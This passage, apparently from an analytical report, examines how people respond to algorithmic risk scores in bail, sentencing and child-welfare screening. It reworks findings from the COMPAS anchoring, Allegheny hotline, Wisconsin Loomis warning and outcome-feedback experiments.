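High score = min(10, COMPAS + 3)

A defendant whose real COMPAS score was 5 therefore appeared as a 2 to one group and an 8 to the other. On average, participants rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 when they saw the lowered scores and 5.96 when they saw the raised ones. A difference that large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.0001).

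Vaccaro and Waldo report that the ratings in the low group were 42.3% lower. However, the two means imply a smaller gap:

(5.96 − 3.88) / 5.96 = 34.9%

The 42.3% almost certainly comes from dividing the difference between the two means by their midpoint (2.08 / 4.92). That is a legitimate way to express a difference, but it doesn't measure how much lower one mean is than the other, which is 35%.

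A more useful measure is the anchoring index, which compares how far the ratings moved with how far the scores moved:

Anchoring index = (mean rating with high score − mean rating with low score) / (high score − low score)

The index is 0 if the scores have no effect and 100% if ratings move as far as the scores do. It is closely related to influence. Suppose everyone starts from an unaided estimate b and moves a share I of the way toward the score r. The two groups' final ratings are then:

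p(high) = b + I × (r(high) − b)

p(low) = b + I × (r(low) − b)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes b and leaves I × (r(high) − r(low)). Dividing by the gap between the scores gives I. So the index estimates average influence even though nobody recorded an estimate before seeing the score.

The reported index, averaged across the 40 defendants, is 56.71%, which is hard to reconcile with the means. The two versions of a score differ by six points when the real score is between 3 and 7. The gap is smaller near the ends of the scale, falling to three points for a real score of 10, because the altered scores can't go below 0 or above 10. If the ten COMPAS scores were equally common in the sample, the average gap would be 5.1 points and the index would be about 41%. Averaging 40 separate ratios gives more weight to defendants with narrow gaps, but this would raise the index only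 to 43% if every rating moved by the same 2.08 points.

The means could produce 57% only if most defendants had scores near the ends of the scale, or if the ratings moved much more for defendants with such scores than for the rest. Some researchers calculate the index from medians instead of means, which might also explain the discrepancy. It seems reasonable to put the influence between 35% (the result if every gap were six points) and 57%, and even 35% is substantial.

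This may not have been automation bias, because a uniform shift leaves most of the information in a score intact. Within each group, a defendant with a higher COMPAS score still had a higher displayed score, except where the limits of the scale created ties (everyone from 7 to 10 became a 10 in the high version). Participants who used the numbers to rank defendants were therefore using them sensibly. The shift damaged calibration, the match between a score and a level of risk. A judge faces the same kind of error when using a tool from a county where defendants fail more or less often. The experiment suggests that people largely accept the overall level of a tool's scores, and it's not clear how participants could have done otherwise, because the profiles didn't show what a typical 5 looked like.

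Ratings can also change without beliefs changing. According to one theory of anchoring, called scale distortion, seeing a number changes how people turn an impression into an answer but not the impression itself. A participant who saw mostly high scores might have concluded that ordinary defendants get a 6 on this scale, without thinking any of them more dangerous. A judge who reacted the same way might write down a higher number and still release the same people.

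Vaccaro reports that participants could only sometimes tell when the scores had influenced them. No group in the experiment saw the same numbers attributed to a person or to chance, so the results can't separate trust in software from anchoring.

### Loaded dice, and whether the result holds up

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether a number that nobody had reason to trust would affect sentencing decisions. The participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, as Englich explains in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), though accounts of the experiment often describe them as judges. They read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time, then rolled dice to determine the sentence that the prosecutor would demand. The dice were loaded to produce either three or nine months. Participants wrote the number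 on their questionnaires, considered whether it was too high or too low, and chose a sentence.

Participants who rolled a three gave sentences of about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine gave about eight. The anchoring index is (8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 50%, lower than the 67% that Vaccaro and Waldo quote for the study. Most participants (79%) had said the number was irrelevant to their decision. In a companion experiment without dice, practicing judges and prosecutors were told that the prosecutor's demand was a random number, and the higher demand again led to longer sentences.

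If a roll of the dice can move the sentence a lawyer chooses halfway to an arbitrary number, the shifted COMPAS scores could have had their effect without anybody trusting the algorithm. But the dice experiment was small, with 52 participants. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) lists its effect as 0.80 standard deviations. The confidence interval, converted to the same units, runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to very large.

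Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in the 20 years since. The indirect evidence is mixed:

- Across 16 studies that compared a high anchor with a low one in legal decisions, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average difference of 0.91 standard deviations. It fell to 0.62 after a correction for unpublished weak results. Legal professionals were only slightly less susceptible than laypeople, and that difference could be chance.
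- *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results from all fields, found a large effect overall but reduced or even null effects for random numbers. This is the most direct reason to doubt the dice result.
- Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave 299 real judges from seven countries a short, medium or long sentence anchor in a simulated appeal. The anchor's estimated effect was larger than that of a relevant precedent, which isn't saying much, because the effect of precedent was barely detectable.
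- A related finding, that numbers flashed too briefly to notice also pull estimates, failed in two large preregistered replications, according to FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in an online record of replications. The dice were in plain view, so this failure bears only weakly on them.

Another problem, which Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021) point out in *Combined Anchoring*, is that many of these studies asked participants whether the anchor was too high or too low before asking for a sentence. A person who has just answered "too low" may choose a higher number to stay consistent, and in one earlier experiment the anchoring effect disappeared when participants didn't have to make the comparison. Imhoff and Nickolaus dropped the question in a preregistered experiment with 475 German law students, and both the prosecution's and the defense's demands still influenced sentences. But those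 demands came from lawyers who knew the case, so considering them may have been rational.

Anchoring on numbers that seem informative is well established, including among people with legal training. It is much less certain that lawyers anchor heavily on numbers they know to be random. The first finding is more relevant here, because a risk score looks informative to a judge even if nobody has validated it.

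### A software fault at a child-welfare hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County decide whether an allegation of child abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. Like judges making bail decisions, they make consequential decisions about people with the help of a predictive score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what the screeners did when some of those scores were wrong.

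The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It uses administrative records on everyone connected with a call, such as past child-welfare cases, criminal justice involvement and use of public benefits. One model predicts whether each child will be placed outside the home, and another predicts whether somebody will call the hotline about the child again. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest one for any child in the family. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation.

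The main fault was in the database queries that supplied the models with data. Some returned zero when the true value wasn't zero, so a model could score a family with a long history as if it had none. A smaller source of error was that people's roles in a case, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, sometimes changed after the tool had run. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so.

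De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores with corrected inputs and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, because screeners had no choice in those cases. This left 11,802 calls.

The screeners were not simply ignoring the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but they changed which ones. Among calls whose correct score made them mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. They also departed from the tool more often when it was wrong:

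| What the screen showed | Correct score | Investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Not mandatory | 57% |
| Score of 11–15 | Higher than shown | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | Same as shown, or lower | Around 30% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to investigate a family with a displayed score of 11 to 15 if its true score was higher, so they were not following the display blindly. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. There is little sign here of errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert.

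The evidence on scores that were too high is weaker. Outside the top band, screeners investigated overestimated families at about the same rate as families with similar scores that were correct. In the top band, they still investigated 57% of the calls labeled mandatory by mistake. These investigations should not all count as errors of commission. Most scoring errors were small, so many of the families probably had true scores just below the threshold, and screeners would have investigated plenty of them without the label, though the number is unknown.

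A corrected score is still a prediction, so a decision that matches it can still be wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also looked at what social workers did after visiting the families. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated and for 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had noticed real problems, although the study could not check this outcome for families whom nobody visited.

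### Why the screeners departed further from wrong scores

Some of the difference between the two studies comes from what they measured. Suppose a screener reads a file and would put the family at 18, but the display shows 12. With an influence of 40%, similar to that in the COMPAS experiment, the screener ends up at:

18 + 0.4 × (12 − 18) = 15.6

Another family is also shown with a score of 12, and the screener's own reading of the file is 12, so the final estimate stays at 12. The screener is then more likely to investigate the first family than the second, which is the pattern De-Arteaga and colleagues found. Yet the wrong score still lowered the estimate for the first family by 2.4 points. Vaccaro and Waldo measured that effect, while the hotline study mostly measured how much of the screener's own judgment remained despite it.

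This can't be the whole explanation, because an influence that strong should have made screeners less likely to investigate high-risk families whose displayed scores were too low, and no such drop was visible. However, the fault replaced facts with zeros, so it probably lowered scores most for families with the longest records, whose risk would have been easiest to see without a score. A fault that lowered scores for families whose risk was harder to see might have done more damage.

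Access to other information is probably the most important difference. The screeners had heard the allegation, and they could look up the administrative records, which still contained the correct facts. The online participants had one paragraph about each defendant and nothing that contradicted the altered score.

Training and time probably mattered too. The screeners had learned to read these records before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired afterward would do as well. The online participants had no such experience. In a pilot, the survey took 15 minutes on average, or about 22 seconds per defendant. Participants' mistakes could lose them a $2 bonus, whereas a screener's mistake could leave a child in danger.

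De-Arteaga and colleagues also credit the screeners' freedom to override the tool. That freedom was surely necessary, but it can't explain the contrast with the COMPAS experiment, because the online participants could enter any rating, while the screeners sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to override the tool.

The size of the errors may better explain part of the result. Vaccaro and Waldo moved nearly every score by three points on a ten-point scale, while most of the hotline's errors were much smaller. Small errors leave little to correct, which may be why screeners seemed to do so little about overestimates. But the screeners did best on some of the largest errors, so small errors can't explain their success with underestimated families.

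Finally, a score can change someone's rating without changing their decision. A participant who moves from a 4 to a 6 has clearly responded to the score, but a judge who makes the same move and detains only people rated above 7 will release the defendant either way. The hotline's staff also had limited capacity, so the total number of investigations could hardly have risen however alarming the scores became. But when a case is close to the threshold, a small shift in the rating can reverse the decision.

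The hotline study gives reason for caution about relying on staff to catch faulty software. The screeners compensated for many wrong scores but apparently didn't discover the fault that caused them. The tool displayed only the final number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that screeners might have spotted the zeros if the tool had listed its inputs, but might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the original records.

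The closest courtroom evidence comes from sentencing in Maryland, where judges received recommendations that people had miscalculated. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of that research, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offenses. The screeners did roughly the opposite, correcting low scores more readily than high ones. Both groups caught some errors, but bail judges may not catch the same kind as either group.

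Bail judges often lack the screeners' advantages. Hearings are short, and in many counties no defense lawyer is there to point out a mistake. The judge may also rely on the same records that produced the score. If a clerk attributes another person's conviction to the defendant, and the error appears in both the PSA score and the criminal history the judge sees, comparing the two won't reveal it.

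## Wisconsin's required warnings and the experiments that tested them

In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ordered five warnings for sentencing reports with COMPAS scores. Vaccaro and Waldo showed their participants one of these warnings. Another disclosed that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on people from Wisconsin. When researchers later tested the court's warnings on 878 people making bail decisions, the warnings changed how risky the defendants seemed but not who got bail. Part of the problem is that a general warning doesn't tell readers how to correct a score, even if it gives them reason to distrust it.

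### The case against COMPAS

Prosecutors in La Crosse County believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk on all three of the tool's scales: pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

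The report already contained a warning not to use the scores to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway, and the judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. The two sentences totaled 11 years, six in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on the ground that the scores had violated the right to due process. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected all three of his arguments on behalf of the court:

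- Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy, because the vendor treats the formula as a trade secret. Bradley replied that he could check the 21 questions and answers about his record that accompanied the scores, and could argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong.
- He argued that a score computed from group data denied him an individual sentence. Bradley agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the matter, but not if the judge weighed it with other factors.
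- He objected that COMPAS takes gender into account. Bradley held that this makes the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on gender.

The reply about accuracy is the weakest, because checking the inputs can reveal a clerk's mistake but not whether the formula turns correct inputs into good predictions. A defense expert had testified that the judge didn't even know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

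The court allowed judges to keep using the scores, within limits. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or be the deciding factor in whether they can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply together, because a judge who concludes that someone can't be supervised safely will usually choose prison.

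Bradley reasonably argued for allowing the scores because the alternative is often untested too. Judges have long used intuition or standard practice to decide questions such as whether to require treatment, and nobody had validated those methods either.

Loomis was a sentencing case, and the defendant did not challenge any other use of COMPAS. Sentences serve purposes such as punishment and deterrence that a prediction of reoffending doesn't address, whereas a bail decision depends mostly on prediction. A risk score therefore suits bail better than sentencing, if it predicts well.

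### What the five warnings tell a judge

Any presentence report with COMPAS scores had to carry a written notice of the limits above and of these five cautions:

1. The vendor has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs its factors and calculates its scores.
2. The scores come from group data, so they can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual.
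3. Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
4. The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a cross-validation study for a Wisconsin population. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
5. The developers intended COMPAS for corrections decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

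The fourth caution describes a score that researchers had tested elsewhere, with mixed results, but not locally. A 2012 New York study found the recidivism scale's accuracy satisfactory. In California, reviewers reported in 2007 that they had no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners, but a 2010 study there found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70 while the violence scale fell short. Bradley listed these studies and added that the court could not judge their reliability.

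So the court left the question to trial judges, who were no better able to answer it. Bradley expected the cautions to help them decide how much weight to give a score. She also wanted the notice to change as evidence emerged, so if someone completed a Wisconsin study, the notice should drop the fourth caution or explain the study's results.

Critics doubted from the start that the warnings would work. In *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, a news item from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the law professor Danielle Citron warns that people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction.

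The Wisconsin court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge said afterward that it would have been exactly the same without COMPAS. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who also ran the experiment on risk scores and priorities with Yiling Chen, argues that such assurances are unreliable because people often defer to automated advice without realizing it. The trial judge may still have been right, but a concession by Loomis's lawyer doesn't settle the question. The lawyer said he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS, which concerns whether the other factors could justify the sentence, not whether the score affected it.

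Later courts have ruled on issues related to those in *Loomis*. According to *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025), a Wisconsin appeals court applied similar reasoning to different facts in *State v. Bolstad* (2021), reversing a sentence because the trial judge hadn't adequately explained it. In *Henderson v. Stensberg* (2020), a federal court allowed a claim that racial bias in COMPAS violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection to proceed. Loomis had not made that argument.

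### Trying the warnings on 878 people

Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, tested whether the Wisconsin notice changes how people use a prediction. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience but no legal training, and used 50 past cases in which they knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants estimated the likelihood of reoffending, stated their confidence and decided whether to grant bail. The experiment applied warnings that a court had written for sentencing to pretrial release.

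With the court's warnings in view, participants gave different risk estimates and reported different levels of confidence. Their bail decisions didn't change, and they got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend. Engel and Grgić-Hlača then varied the experiment to see whether some feature of the notice or the task was to blame:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings in plain language | Essentially the same |
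| Plain language, plus a statement that the predictions have low accuracy | Essentially the same |
| Court's warnings, with no unaided decision beforehand | Bail decisions still unaffected |
| More cases of violent crime, with predictions of either general or violent crime | No change |
| Feedback on outcomes and payment for correct answers | Small, weakly significant effect |
| Feedback, payment and strong graphical warnings | Significant effect: participants followed the advice less, particularly when it was closer to the truth |

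The plain-language version makes it unlikely that legal wording was the main obstacle. In the basic design, participants decided on bail before they saw the prediction, and people who have just made a decision may not want to change it, regardless of the prediction or the warning. But the warnings didn't affect bail decisions even when that first decision was removed.

A warning, like a change in the score, can also change people's estimates of risk without changing their decisions. That would explain the pattern even if no one ignored the warning, although with 50 different cases, one would expect some estimates to be close to the threshold for denying bail.

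The experiment could have missed a small effect on bail decisions. If participants were split about equally among the eight versions and the comparison group, each group had around 100 people, not many more than the 75 per group in Vaccaro and Waldo's test. "Weakly significant" usually means a p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, so the result for feedback and payment alone could quite easily be chance. The participants also were not judges, who see these notices repeatedly and have experience with the cases.

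The last version, which combined feedback, money and graphics, had the most worrying result. It was the first to make people rely less on the prediction, but they discounted it more in the cases where it deserved more trust. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's result is therefore evidence that a stronger warning can replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. This may be because warned readers find it easiest to dismiss predictions that conflict with their first impressions, which is also when an accurate prediction is most useful.

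### Why distrust is not a correction

Most of Wisconsin's cautions give a judge little to act on. Trade secrecy is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't determine whether a formula is accurate. The second caution, about group data, applies to every statistical tool, including those that predict well, so it can't help a judge tell good scores from bad ones.

The caution about race at least seems to point in a direction, and a judge might respond by treating every minority defendant's score as too high. That could be a mistake. Suppose that a "high" label means a 60% chance of rearrest and a "low" label a 20% chance, for Black and white defendants alike. If the tool labels 500 of 1,000 Black defendants "high", then 200 of the 600 who are not rearrested had that label, or 33%. If it labels 200 of 1,000 white defendants "high", the figure is 80 out of 720, or 11%. Black defendants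 who stay out of trouble are three times as likely to have had the "high" label, yet the label means the same thing for both groups. Lowering only the Black defendants' scores would make the predictions of rearrest worse. (It might still be justified if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, but the notice doesn't settle that.)

The fourth caution is the most relevant to an unvalidated score, and a little arithmetic shows how limited its value is. The earlier example had a judge whose unaided estimates typically missed by 20 percentage points and a score that missed by 10. Now suppose that the tool comes from a place with more reoffending, so in this court it also reads 10 points too high for everyone. If the judge gives the score a weight w and the remaining errors are independent, then:

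Expected squared error = w² × (10² + 10²) + (1 − w)² × 20²

Taking the square root gives a typical error in percentage points:

| What the judge does | Weight on the score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the score as if it were accurate locally | 0.80 | 12.0 |
| Reduces the weight by the ideal amount | 0.67 | 11.5 |
| Distrusts the score heavily | 0.20 | 16.2 |
| Subtracts 10 points, then uses the score | 0.80 | 8.9 |

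A judge who reacts perfectly to the warning gains half a point of accuracy, but one who overreacts does worse than a judge who never read it. Accuracy improves much more when the judge knows the size and direction of the error. A local validation study could reveal both, but a notice that no such study exists doesn't provide that information. A warning such as "In this county, 10 of every 100 people labeled high missed court" would be much more useful.

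This example uses numbers favorable to the score, and a weaker tool would justify more distrust. But a judge who reads only that a study is missing can't tell how much distrust the tool deserves.

### Warnings that reduced copied mistakes

Warnings have worked better in a simulated diagnosis task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an imaginary disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture showed dark and light cells, and the correct diagnosis depended on which color was more common. Participants first practiced with feedback until they could apply the rule.

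Participants then classified 60 pictures with an AI recommendation displayed above each one. The supposed AI was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other 10, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. None of those 10 appeared among the first ten pictures, so that participants wouldn't lose trust at the outset. Finally, participants classified 25 more pictures without the AI, so Vicente and Matute could check whether they had kept its bias.

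The first experiment had 175 university students. Before starting, one group read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The third group made more mistakes on the misleading pictures over time, and in the second half of the assisted phase it made significantly more than the group that had read about the 20% error rate (p = 0.022).

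Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasizing errors protected people better than emphasizing accuracy, but this experiment doesn't support that comparison well. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups barely differed in that half (p = 0.997). The three groups also didn't differ significantly on the misleading pictures once the AI was gone. On new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, people followed the AI's old bias 54% of the time if they had been given no figure, 45% if they had read "20% wrong" and 46% if they had read "80% correct". Those differences could also be due to chance.

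The other two experiments give better support for a general warning. In the second, with 198 participants, a message about possible AI errors and biases reduced the bias that people acquired. In the third, with 243 participants, the message again gave some protection, but people who had AI help still made more errors than a group that worked without it.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the bail experiment. Participants who distrusted a recommendation could look at the picture again and see which color was more common, so the warning only had to prompt a check they already knew how to make. Rereading a defendant's profile, however, does not reveal whether that person will reoffend.

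The AI's errors were also easier to learn, because they all involved the same kind of picture. A recidivism tool may be wrong about two defendants with similar records for unrelated reasons. Vicente and Matute's main measure also counted mistakes only on pictures the AI got wrong, so general distrust would have improved the result. In the bail experiment, distrust could also make decisions worse, because people could reject good advice.

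Timing may also matter. Vicente and Matute's participants read the message just before a single session and saw each picture together with its recommendation. In the basic bail design, people formed a judgment before they saw the prediction. The court's warnings still didn't work when that step was removed, so timing alone can't explain the difference. Neither experiment followed people for months, and a Wisconsin judge who has seen the same five cautions in hundreds of reports may stop reading them.

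### Requiring evidence instead of a disclaimer

A legislature can require courts to test whether a risk score works, as California's SB 36 does, instead of warning judges that nobody knows. If an agency met the law's first deadline and then took the full three years allowed between studies, its third study would be due by January 2027. The law can't ensure that judges will use the results well, but the studies can produce local failure rates, which would make warnings more specific.

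Other laws use the word "validated" more loosely. Bradley cites an Ohio statute that directed the state's corrections department to choose "a single validated risk assessment tool", and a Louisiana statute that let some courts use a validated tool before sentencing. In 2018, PBS Wisconsin reported that a legislative committee generally supported a bill to let judges consider a "validated" pretrial assessment at bail hearings. If a study from another state is enough, requiring validation adds little protection. COMPAS could have qualified in Wisconsin in 2016 based on the New York study, even though the state Supreme Court was ordering a warning about the lack of a Wisconsin study.

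The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which doesn't bind American courts, takes a third approach by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. Article 14, which sets this requirement, mentions automation bias by name. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

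Vicente and Matute note that current legislation doesn't define adequate supervision. Their first experiment suggests that awareness of an AI's errors may not be enough to keep people from copying them. The uninformed participants copied the AI's mistakes more than the other participants did, yet when asked afterward how often it had been wrong, they answered 22% on average, fairly close to the true figure of 17%.

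## Experiments that told people how defendants turned out

In two experiments with bail cases and a validated score, showing people what defendants later did didn't help them learn how far to trust the score. It had no detectable effect in one experiment and made predictions worse in the other. Seeing outcomes did help when people had badly overestimated how common reoffending was, or when an adviser was always right or always wrong. Judges are in a harder position than any of these participants because they see outcomes only for the people they release.

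### Advice that changed few predictions

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, ran three studies with the same 50 defendants from Broward County. They recruited Americans online who said they had served on a jury. Participants read a short description of each defendant's sex, age, charge and record, predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a computer program's prediction and gave their own prediction and confidence rating again.

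The program was a simple statistical model that the researchers built from the county's records as a stand-in for COMPAS, whose formula is secret. It predicted correctly for 34 of the 50 defendants, and participants read that it was 68% accurate, so the score was validated and its stated accuracy was correct. It usually erred by missing someone who reoffended. It predicted reoffending for only 16 defendants (the article's text gives 18, but its list of cases has 16), while 24 reoffended.

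In the first study, 103 participants made 5,150 predictions and changed 390 of them after seeing the advice, 340 toward it and 50 away from it. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still below the program's 68%.

The program's influence was somewhat greater than the 390 changes suggest, because participants had already agreed with it in 3,692 cases. In the other 1,458, they switched to its answer 23% of the time, which is still low enough to be algorithm aversion. The reported accuracy rates imply that the program was right in about 64% of these disagreements, so a participant who couldn't tell good advice from bad would have done best to switch every time.

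Participants apparently couldn't tell when the advice was right. Their accuracy rose by about 1.4 percentage points. It would have risen by about the same amount if they had chosen their 340 switches to the advice at random from the cases where they disagreed with it, and their 50 moves away from it at random from the cases where they agreed.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also conclude that advice had a stronger effect when it predicted no reoffending. Participants made 260 changes in that direction and only 130 in the other. But they had started out predicting reoffending much more often than the program did, which left more room for changes toward leniency. The study's totals and percentages make it possible to work out what happened among the disagreements alone:

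| Program's prediction | Participant first disagreed | Then switched to the program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 309 | 87 (28%) |
| Will not reoffend | 1,149 | 253 (22%) |

People who disagreed with the program were, if anything, more likely to follow it when it predicted a crime. The gap is small enough that it could be chance, but it does not support the idea that people prefer lenient advice.

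Participants whose first answer matched the program's ended up more confident, at about 5.6 on the seven-point scale, than those who kept an answer it had contradicted, at 4.6. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that agreement raises confidence and disagreement lowers it. That is probably right, although their regression compares levels of confidence after the advice, not changes, and people would tend to agree with the program on easy cases they were already sure about. *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, a 2026 experiment on AI recommendations, also suggests that people respond differently to advice that confirms what they think. That experiment gave no feedback, and its participants showed no learning over time in the aggregate.

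People had good reason to feel surer when this program agreed with them, because they were then right about 70% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Agreement with a coin flip would leave their accuracy at 60%. But someone who doesn't know that a score is random will probably find its agreement just as reassuring, so an unvalidated score could make a judge more confident but no more accurate.

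### Fifty outcomes and no detectable change

In the second study, participants learned after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. One group of 20 saw the cases in random order, and four other groups of 20 saw them in orders chosen to control the program's early predictions. In the published sequences, the program correctly predicted the outcomes for 16 of the first 20 defendants in the "good advice" group and 8 of the first 20 in the "bad advice" group. Of the remaining two groups, one began with mostly predictions of reoffending and the other with mostly predictions of no reoffending.

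Participants who saw outcomes responded to the advice much as those in the first study had, and the program's early record made no detectable difference.

However, groups of 20 could easily miss a moderate effect. Participants in the first study changed 7.6% of their predictions. Judging by the standard errors that Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report for other groups of this size, feedback would have had to raise that figure to about 13% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Two groups of 20 would have to differ by about seven percentage points, so the researchers might not have detected a change even if the "bad advice" group had almost stopped responding to the program.

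The outcomes also gave participants limited evidence about the program's accuracy. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 58 cases to distinguish a program that is right 68% of the time from a coin flip, and participants saw 50. When the program was wrong in the first study, participants' unaided answers had also been wrong about two thirds of the time, so its mistakes usually gave them no reason to trust it less than their own judgment.

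### Paying people to follow the advice

The third study dropped the feedback and offered money instead, again with 20 people per group. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared each group with the unpaid participants in the first study:

| What earned or lost money | Predictions changed after advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first study) | 7.6% | 61.6% |
| Being right or wrong | 7.4% | 59.6% |
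| Same, with a larger loss for wrongly predicting a crime | 6.0% | 61.1% |
| Same, with a larger loss for missing a reoffender | 8.6% | 58.4% |
| Following the advice, with a small loss for departing and being wrong | 13.8% | 61.3% |
| Following the advice, with a large loss for departing and being wrong | 15.5% | 64.5% |

Financial penalties changed participants' predictions even before they saw the advice. Those who stood to lose more by wrongly predicting a crime were 6.8 percentage points less likely to predict one, and those who stood to lose more by failing to predict one were 10.9 points more likely. But paying participants for accuracy didn't make them rely more on the program, even though it was more accurate than they were. They used its advice significantly more only when the researchers paid them to follow it.

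The two payment schemes for following the advice should have had quite different effects. Following it always earned 10 pence. In the scheme with the small loss, a correct departure earned 50 pence and a wrong one cost 20, so departing paid better on average for anyone whose chance q of being right satisfied:

0.5q − 0.2(1 − q) > 0.1

That gives q > 43%. With the large loss, a correct departure earned only 20 pence and a wrong one cost 50, which raises the threshold to 86%. Participants who thought their own answer was more likely right than wrong should therefore have ignored the advice under the first scheme. But reliance rose by similar amounts under both schemes, so participants may have responded more to the guaranteed payment than to the odds, although a moderate difference between the schemes could again have gone undetected. Such an incentive would presumably increase reliance on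 a worthless score too. Accuracy was higher under the large-loss scheme here because the program happened to be better than the participants.

### Why outcomes made risk estimates worse

The larger test is Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), with 1,156 participants in its pretrial part. Each estimated the risk that 40 released defendants would miss court or be rearrested, in steps of 10 percentage points. Green and Chen built the risk score from court records, much like the one in their later experiment on priorities, and validated it with an AUC of 0.66. They assigned participants at random to one of six conditions:

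- no score;
- the score alone;
- an answer form already filled in with the score, which participants could change;
- an unaided estimate first, then the score and a chance to revise;
- the score with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it;
- the score, followed by the defendant's actual outcome after each estimate.

Green and Chen marked every estimate with a formula based on the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts:

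Mark = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was rearrested and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% earns 0.91 if the defendant succeeds and 0.51 if the defendant fails. Participants received five cents times the mark. If the true risk is p and the participant answers q, the average mark is:

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so participants earned most by stating what they really believed. The average marks were:

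| Condition | Average mark |
|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 |
| Score, then the outcome | 0.751 |
| Score alone | 0.774 |
| Own estimate, then the score | 0.782 |
| The model itself | 0.803 |

Participants in the other two conditions did better than those given no score, and did not differ significantly from those given the score alone. Small differences in these results reflect large differences in skill. Someone who answered 50% for every defendant would get exactly 0.75. Since 32.3% of the sample failed, answering 30% for everyone would earn about 0.781, which only the best group matched.

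Participants who saw outcomes did no better than those who had no score because they began to treat risk as all or nothing. On the first defendant, 42.9% of them gave the same figure as the model. After they saw one outcome, that share dropped to an average of 26.4% for the remaining cases, and answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common. An outcome is always a yes or a no, so a participant who estimated 30% and then learned that the defendant succeeded might well have felt that 0% was the right answer.

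Three in ten defendants with a 30% risk fail, so 30% is the correct answer for each of them. That answer earns 0.79 on average, while 0% earns 0.70 and 100% earns 0.30. Changing a quarter of participants' answers from a correct 30% to 0% would produce roughly the whole gap between 0.774 and 0.751.

Green and Chen ran the same six conditions with 732 people who assessed loan applications. Telling people the outcomes lowered their average mark there too, from 0.802 with the score alone to 0.779, though this was still better than the 0.757 of people without a score. Feedback therefore seems to be harmful fairly generally, but it canceled practically all the benefit of the score only in the bail cases.

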